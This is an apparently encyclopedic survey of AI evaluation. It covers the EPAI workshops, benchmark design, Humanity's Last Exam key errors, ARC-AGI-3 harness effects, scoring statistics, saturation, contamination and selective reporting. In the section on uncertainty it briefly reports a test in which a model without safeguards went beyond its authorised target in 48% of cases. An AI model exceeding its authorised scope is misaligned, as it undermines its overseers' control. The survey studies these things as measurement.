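# Evaluating progress in AI: measurement, benchmarks, milestones and forecasts of societal impact

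## What it means to evaluate progress in AI

Evaluating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means working out what AI systems can do, how fast their abilities are growing and how that growth affects society. Researchers compare systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also time AI against skilled people, extrapolate past trends, collect forecasts and survey the firms and workers who use the technology. Policymakers want the results because they have to prepare for a technology before it arrives.

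In 2020 the organisers of the first workshop on Evaluating Progress in AI (EPAI) divided the subject into four tasks: measuring progress, developing benchmarks, characterising milestones and forecasting the effects of AI advances on society. The list appeared in a call for papers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The organisers were Emilia Gómez, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Giuditta De Prato of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia. The workshop took place online on 4 September 2020 as part of ECAI 2020, the European AI conference.

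The EPAI 2020 programme was varied. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone spoke about "canaries", milestones that give early warning of transformative progress. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked how anyone could tell that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like ability across most intellectual work. Hao Song and Peter Flach applied item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, to benchmarks. Other speakers covered an official definition of AI for the European Commission, the publication patterns behind benchmark research, and test sites for weeding robots.

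In the EPAI 2020 call, the organisers described measuring the best systems on narrow tasks as useful and "fairly easy to do", but wrote that the real difficulty is mapping those results onto more general AI and onto its benefits and risks for society. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers were skipping this step by treating a handful of influential benchmarks as stand-ins for general ability, and a top score on one of them as progress towards flexible, general systems.

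Less than a year before EPAI, the AI Index, a Stanford project that compiles data on the field, had brought together over 150 experts from computer science, economics, law and policy. They met on 30 October 2019 and gave more than 40 talks. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, boiled these down to six problems:

1. Nobody agrees on what AI is, and anyone who counts AI papers, AI firms or AI jobs needs a definition first.
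2. It is unclear what to credit as technical progress. Researchers mostly compare accuracy on public datasets, where a gain can come from fitting the quirks of one dataset, and they drop easy datasets for harder ones, which breaks any long series.
3. Publication records could show who does AI research and where it leads, but analysts need better ways to use them.
4. Economic effects, above all on jobs, are hard to measure, partly because skills, software and data are intangible.
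5. Effects on development, diversity and human rights leave few structured data behind.
6. The risks of systems already in use, from surveillance to faked video, lack metrics.

Susan Athey, the economist who opened the day, described a difficulty that underlies several of these. People care about long-term outcomes, such as a pupil's earnings after a change in schooling, but cannot wait ten years to see them, so they need short-term measures that predict those outcomes. She also warned that raising a short-term measure can work directly against the long-term goal.

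### Four things that people call progress

Someone who says that AI is progressing may mean that the best score on some test has improved. The standard example is ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

Progress can also mean the same performance for less money, which a chart of record scores would not show. In 2022 users paid about $25 to generate a million words with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By 2023 they paid almost $1 for equivalent performance from Meta's Llama 2 7B, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

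Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, wanted such changes on the books. Three of these researchers went on to organise EPAI. They write the value of a system to a user as

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where $B(\psi)$ is the benefit of performance $\psi$, and each $C_x(r_x)$ is the cost of one resource, such as data, expert knowledge, human labour, computation or time. Users weigh these differently, so a single $U$ for everybody rarely exists. The fallback is the Pareto surface: the set of systems that no rival can match on every count and beat on at least one. An advance is progress if it pushes that surface outwards. When they plotted error against power consumption for 22 papers on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, most of the systems lay behind the surface. Something else was as good on both counts and better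 on one.

A third meaning is range, the number of different things a system can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Range also affects cost. Martínez-Plumed and his co-authors point out that early speech recognisers needed hours of adjustment for each new user, while later general ones needed none. If building a system costs $C$ and adapting it to user $j$ costs $C^j$, the total for $n$ users is $C + \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$. With many users, the adaptation costs outweigh the building cost, so it is worth spending more on generality at the start.

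Last, people may mean that AI is more widely used or has more effect on the world. In 2026, this kind of progress looks more modest than the scores suggest. Polling for Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and tracks AI, found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). Wider use also doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. Companies that replaced call-centre staff with phone menus and voice recognition cut their wage bills, but their customers lost time and got frustrated. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use this case to show how a firm can profit from a system that is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves other people worse off.

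Pachocki's proposal, from November 2026, does not fit neatly under any of these. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text outside its training data, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's log-perplexity went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce what he describes as groundbreaking mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. He hopes the industry will use this number to set limits on development. Pachocki concedes that it corresponds to no task anyone cares about, that it ignores gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*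 reports objections from researchers at Google DeepMind, who point out that a low score does not prove accuracy, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who points out that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. The second objection looks more damaging to a shared limit, because OpenAI measured these figures on its own internal code, which other laboratories do not have.

### The vocabulary of testing

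MNIST is a simple benchmark that illustrates the basic terms. Each item, meaning one question or task in a benchmark, is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit that the system has to identify. Freiesleben and Zezulka count four parts in a benchmark of this type: a problem to solve, a dataset with some items set aside for evaluation, a metric (here the share of correct answers) and a public ranking. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so researchers consider MNIST solved.

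Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford notes that people use the word "benchmark" loosely, to mean a family of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a pass mark for a decision. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo attributes part of the disagreement over whether benchmarks "work" to this loose usage, because one side defends them as a guide for research while the other criticizes their use as proof that a product is ready.

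Benchmarks guide research. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), recalls that in 1987 a speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed the AI of the day doing no better than "dumb" statistical methods, and that the result helped to dry up funding. In 2012 a neural network's victory on ImageNet brought funding and interest back. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a more favourable account of DARPA's shared tests, in which they laid the groundwork for the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. Both accounts can be true, since the tests hurt symbolic AI and helped machine learning.

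A harness is the software around a model during a test, which determines the model's tools, memory, time limit and number of attempts. A model that can run code and try again faces different test conditions from one that must answer once, even if the questions are identical. This is a problem for anyone who collects scores. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from outside. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the outside results generally come from different harnesses for different models.

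Every claim of "human-level" AI relies on a human baseline, which is the score or working time of people given the same tasks. These baselines are often unreliable. At the 2019 Stanford workshop, Christopher Potts, who works on language, said that such claims are always about scores on narrow benchmarks, though readers take them to be about general human abilities, and that the comparisons often underestimate people. He gave the example of "Father Chrostmas is also known as", which a person would complete with "Santa Claus" despite the typo, but which language systems of that time could well get wrong.

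A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in October 2026.

### From a test item to an effect on society

Drawing a conclusion about society from an AI test takes six inferences in sequence. Researchers first combine a model's answers into a score. They then put scores from many benchmarks onto one scale to compare systems that never took the same test. They plot the results against release dates to estimate a trend. Next, they choose a milestone, a described event or capability whose arrival they take to mark a stage of progress, and check whether the trend has reached it. For a milestone still ahead, a forecaster estimates a date or a probability. Finally, someone infers an effect on jobs, science or security. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are sound.

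ImageNet allows a program five guesses per photograph and counts the item as correct if one of them matches the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A program that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks. One that guesses two other schnauzers, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although its guesses are close to the right breed and may describe the rest of the scene. Scores also depend on the particular test images. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. An ImageNet score is therefore decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong outside the benchmark.

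The scale rests on the assumption that there is one thing to measure. Scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together, so Epoch AI can combine them into a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its staff say they do not know why the scores move together. There may be a general ability, something like IQ, or companies may buy training data for every domain before each release. If the second explanation is right, the index is a weak guide to any domain the companies have neglected. To establish a trend, researchers also have to account for changes of test, because they retire the easy datasets. To establish a milestone, they have to answer Potts's complaint about what "human-level" means.

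The loudest current argument is about forecasts and effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. Several forecasters have extended METR's curve towards AI that does years of human work on its own. The writer Ramez Naam objected in November 2026 that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real research work. On his reading, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tests favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, so his case rests on two companies.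 Even a correct forecast of capability would not settle when the effects arrive. Erik Brynjolfsson told the 2019 workshop that firms take a long time to reorganise around AI, so productivity gains lag well behind the spending.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an image for all this from the testing theorist Michael Kane: the inferences are the spans of a bridge, and one failing span can bring down the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a worry that is easy to miss. Every span can be sound and there may still be no bridge, because the spans do not meet. He writes it as

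$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Having good grounds for each of two successive inferences does not guarantee good grounds for the two in sequence. Suppose that a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text, and that a law firm separately finds that its lawyers produce sound memos with an AI research tool. Both findings may be correct, but together they do not support an inference from the benchmark to legal practice, because the firm tested a different system on different work, with people checking the output. The firm's result would stand even if nobody had ever run the benchmark. Reynolds also cites a real case in which a link in the argument was missing. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations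 on more than 17% of queries.

### Later workshops

Researchers have kept meeting on these questions, but their concerns have changed. In December 2024 the organisers of *Evaluating Evaluations*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, observed that there was no standard for assessing the wider social effects of generative AI. On 14 October 2025 more than 40 experts met at the Brookings Institution in Washington to discuss agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that the experts wanted tests that predict behaviour after deployment, and that the hosts planned further meetings at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley during 2026. Hernández-Orallo, one of the EPAI organisers, gave a keynote at the EurIPS workshop in Copenhagen on 6 December 2025, where the organisers spoke of an "evaluation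 crisis" and asked who can credibly judge models that rival human judgement. Stanford AIMS's *AI Measurement Science*, held in San Francisco on 9 October 2026, focused on systems that act on their surroundings, developers who optimise for known tests, and quantities that change while researchers measure them. The 2020 call had asked for new benchmarks and indicators, and covered employment, regulation and the uptake of AI across industries. The later meetings still cover social effects, but benchmarks are now plentiful and the organisers spend more time on whether to trust them.

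## How a benchmark is built and scored

Whether a benchmark deserves trust depends largely on choices its builders make before any model takes it. They name an ability, write or collect items that require it, fix the correct answers, ask experts to review them and usually keep some items private. They also test people for comparison, choose a harness, score the models and estimate how much chance could have affected the scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and ARC-AGI-3 show most of what can go wrong. HLE, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 2,500 hard academic questions, and its main weakness is its answer key. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small puzzle games, and scores on it depend heavily on the harness.

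### Naming the ability

The ARC-AGI-3 team started by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four parts of this ability that the games are meant to test: exploring an unfamiliar environment, building a model of it, working out the goal and planning how to reach it.

HLE's target is defined more loosely. When *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026, the University of Sydney (2026) described it as a probe of the outer limits of what current AI cannot do. This description defines the test by where models fail, so its content depends on which models were available when the builders chose the questions.

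Many benchmark builders don't explicitly define what they are measuring. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to debate whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Builders also tend to test whatever is easy to score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage went to hallucination, 31% to reliable performance, and none to evading human oversight or self-replication.

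### Writing questions that models fail

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). One question asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submitted questions with answers, and leading models of the time tried to solve them. A question went forward only if the models failed, because a test that models have already mastered can't distinguish between them. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions.

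Two rounds of expert review followed. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer can see whether a chemistry question is clear and looks difficult, but can rarely work through the chemistry to check the answer.

When HLE came out in January 2025, no model reached 10%. This is weak evidence about how much those models knew, because the filter had removed most of the questions they could answer. About a year later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported scores of 40.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the original questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

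### Wrong answers in the key

In 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to audit HLE's biology and chemistry questions. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when compared with the published literature, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

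In their reply, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Some of the gap between these figures and the earlier ones may arise because "misleading" covers more than "wrong". Even the lower figure is high for an exam.

Careless question writers are only part of the explanation, because the filter itself concentrates errors. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong answer in the key. Current models fail 30% of the 950 sound questions, which is 285. They also fail all 50 faulty ones, because a correct response does not match a wrong key. The filter keeps 335 questions, of which 50, or about 15%, are faulty. The error rate has tripled without anybody making a new mistake. In general, if a share $b$ of the candidates is faulty and models fail a share $f$ of the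 sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)f}$$

The share of faulty questions rises when the filter uses stronger models. If they fail only 10% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 95 of those along with the 50 faulty ones, so more than a third of the test is faulty. Unless the human review removes the faulty questions, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85% on the first of these tests and about 66% on the second.

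The example is a little too neat, since a model can sometimes match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions and give some idea of how this plays out. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. Then they tested models on the original and corrected versions, averaging five runs per question:

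| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Many corrections to HLE changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the 668 does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the test is broken. The table can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed, which is a better measure. Apart from random variation between runs, only those questions can change a model's overall score, so dividing the gain on the whole test by the gain on those questions gives their share of the test. That share is about 26% for most of the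 models. Some of those changes repaired only notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower.

One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of proposals is accepted if the same model plays both roles. The answer key gave less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have lost the point.

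The corrections left the order of the models on the whole test unchanged, so the original HLE was still usable for ranking them, but it understated the scores of the models in the table by 8 to 12 points. The corrected answer key may also be biased. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence during the repair, so where experts were unsure, the new key may favour the answers models tend to give.

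A total score hides faulty questions. They show up in question-by-question results, for instance when strong models fail an item that weaker ones pass or all give the same "wrong" answer. The Johns Hopkins and Stanford researchers want developers to publish these results routinely, and have compiled 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is feasible.

### Private questions and human scores

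HLE's organisers also hold a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, the published ones may have been in its training data, a problem called contamination. But outsiders cannot check the answers to private questions. FutureHouse and Alibaba found HLE's errors only because the questions were public.

ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games and uses a "semi-private" set for its official scores. It does not publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set. The gap might come from familiarity with the public games, or the public games might be easier. A tester would need two sets of matched difficulty to tell these explanations apart.

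To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones.

This helps to explain two human figures that seem to conflict. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Presumably the first figure means that somebody could finish every game, while individual players leave some levels unfinished or take more steps than the baseline. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is still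 a good reason not to read "100%" as the average person's score.

A human baseline would be much harder to establish for HLE. Few people know both Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy, so the baseline would have to come from a group of people with different expertise.

### The harness

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a two-dimensional, turn-based game with no instructions. The model receives each frame as text, along with the level number, and chooses an action. It has to work out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and its rules get more complicated in later levels.

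The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes with the human baseline. A model that takes many more actions than people do to finish a level gets less credit than one that takes about as many. ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience a system needs before it understands something new, which a count of finished games would not measure.

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra from two official harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning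 effort the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is due to memory, a problem OpenAI had identified in July when it investigated Sol's poor results. After every action, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

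With full memory and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100.

Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and notes that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large jump. The article's headline overstates the harness's role, because Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, on public games that were if anything easier for it. A good harness therefore cannot be the whole reason for Astra's score.

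*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If ARC Prize could reproduce that result, it would suggest that some models could play these games well even before Astra, and that the Standard harness understated their ability. So far, the result comes only from a company promoting its own software.

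Astra has two official scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since no model gets special treatment. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from the product. ARC Prize reports both, labeled separately, on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver and a program to track the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so that result is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

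A harness for testing customer-service agents may include a simulated customer played by another model. Caban describes an experiment that compared simulated shoppers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulated shoppers were unusually polite and asked more questions than real people do.

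### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice items are easy to mark. Free-text answers are harder, even with a key, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "0.5" and "one half". Humanity's Last Exam uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to compare each response with the key. This is a fairly safe use of a model because it only has to recognise a match.

It is much riskier to use a model grader where there is no key, as with a legal memo or a research plan. The grader then works from a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and its judgement becomes part of the measurement. Researchers should therefore check graders against people, and raw agreement is misleading for this. Suppose that a model and a human expert each pass 90% of answers. Even if both passed answers at random, they would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa,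 a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportion does not represent the whole field. He suggests a minimum of 0.67 on a related scale, Krippendorff's alpha, for exploratory work and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. High agreement does not prove that the graders are right, since they can share a bias, especially if they come from the same company.

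Fixed scoring rules can also fail. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

A benchmark score depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted as much as on how each answer is marked. Suppose a model solves an item on 30% of tries. If the benchmark gives credit when any of five attempts succeeds, the model has a $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, chance of credit. If all five must succeed, the chance is about 0.2%. Averaging the five, as Zhai and colleagues did on HLE, gives an expected score of 30%. Each rule suits some purpose. Counting any success makes sense when a user can easily recognise a right answer, such as a program that passes its tests. Someone relying on an agent to make payments would care more about the probability that every run succeeds. A score is hard to interpret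 without the number of attempts and the rule for counting them.

### How uncertain a score is

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its builders could have asked. If a model has a probability $p$ of getting a random item right, its score on $n$ items varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50% on a 43-item test, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/43}$, or about 7.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. A second model that scores 58% on the same test may therefore well be no better.

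Small samples are common because testing is expensive. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much models' reasoning varies from run to run, used only 50 HLE questions. At a score of 40%, the standard error on 50 questions is about 7 points, and on all 2,500 it is about 1 point. Even on the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was little more than noise.

Running the test several times averages out a model's inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few items. If a model always solves half of the 43 items and never solves the other half, the standard error is still 7.6 points after five runs. It falls to 3.4 points only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each item on every run. Most cases lie between these two, so a tester who treats five runs of 43 items as 215 independent results will be overconfident in the score.

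The formula also covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors in the answer key, which moved HLE scores by several times their sampling error, and the effects of the harness.

The usual formula for the standard error of a pass or failure rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, breaks down when the observed rate is 0 or 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. Putting $p = 0$ into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain after any number of trials. A better method is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials, which is about $3/n$. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about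 3%, and lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take around 3,000 trials.

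## How benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Sampling error makes this happen well before anyone scores 100%. Suppose that one model fails 2% of the tasks in some field and another fails 4%, so the second makes twice as many mistakes. For the gap between them to equal two standard errors, a benchmark needs about

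$$n \approx \frac{4\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{0.02^2} = 580$$

items, or somewhat fewer if both models take the same ones. Many well-known benchmarks have far fewer, and on a 43-item test these two models would make about one mistake and about two.

Researchers often keep using a benchmark after this point. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily a model produces abusive text. By 2023 its scores no longer distinguished between versions of GPT, but the test remained in wide use after 2024.

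### Thousands of benchmark histories

Record scores on a benchmark can level off even if the benchmark is not saturated. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note that the technology may have stopped improving or researchers may have lost interest. They collected results up to mid-2021 on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository. Only about half had results from three or more dates.

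Among 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks with longer records, steady growth was the most common shape, with 460 curves. Another 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped. In that last group, it would have been wrong to declare the benchmark finished during the flat stretch.

The study is better at showing that curves flatten than at showing why. To compare benchmarks that use different metrics, Ott and colleagues expressed each improvement as a share of the total gain:

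$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the current record, $R_{i-1}$ the one before it, $A$ the first result and $M$ the last record. Since $M$ is not the best attainable score, a benchmark stuck at 60% can look the same as one stuck at 99%. The researchers knew they needed the best attainable scores, but almost no benchmark had one recorded. They also estimated, from a sample of 365 papers, that the repository held only about a third of all record results. Missing records can make a rising curve look flat.

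The most popular 10% of language datasets in the repository appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In a sample of popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did.

*The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) linked the entries on more than twenty popular benchmarks to the underlying papers to identify communities of researchers. A follow-up, *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021), covered 25 benchmarks and around 2,000 results. It found that communities that spanned several institutions and worked on a benchmark for a long time were more likely to set records. The benchmarks were all popular, so the finding may not hold for the majority of benchmarks, which receive little attention.

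*AI research* (2021), from the European Commission's monitoring service AI Watch, warns on the basis of this work that very quick progress on a benchmark may mean researchers are fitting their systems to the test. It may equally mean that the technology has improved, and record scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

### Telling the causes apart

The best check on a rising score is to test the model on new problems. If a model does as well on problems written after its training data ended as on the old ones, it did not get its score by memorising the old ones. A lower score on the new problems suggests contamination, meaning that the old problems were in the training data, if the new ones are no harder. Testers can also look for contamination directly by asking a model to recite a problem or its answer from memory.

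Tuning to the test is harder to detect. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks in a benchmark's style without using the benchmark's own items, and the model will then do well on new items in that style too. The sign of this tuning is a gain that disappears when the same ability is tested in another form.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data within a fixed training budget. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data. The extra data brought only limited gains on other tasks, which suggests that it tuned the model to Arena.

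If faulty items hold scores down, repairing them raises the scores, as happened on Humanity's Last Exam. If the models are the problem, experts can explain the failures, which gradually disappear as models improve. Telling these causes apart requires results for each question. The item-level data paper plots the total scores of 66 older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and of 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The newer models score higher, but readers cannot tell from the totals whether these models know more or have seen the questions.

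### Choosing which score to publish

Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change in the model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies now mostly establish the state of the art in press releases and blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. Outsiders can detect selective reporting only by comparing the published results with a full set of results that the company did not choose.

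On Chatbot Arena, selection took another form. The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from paired contests. On the Arena's scale, the model gives the probability that A beats B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let some companies test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

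Picking the best of several measurements inflates a score even when all the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and on average the best of 27 identical versions would score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high.

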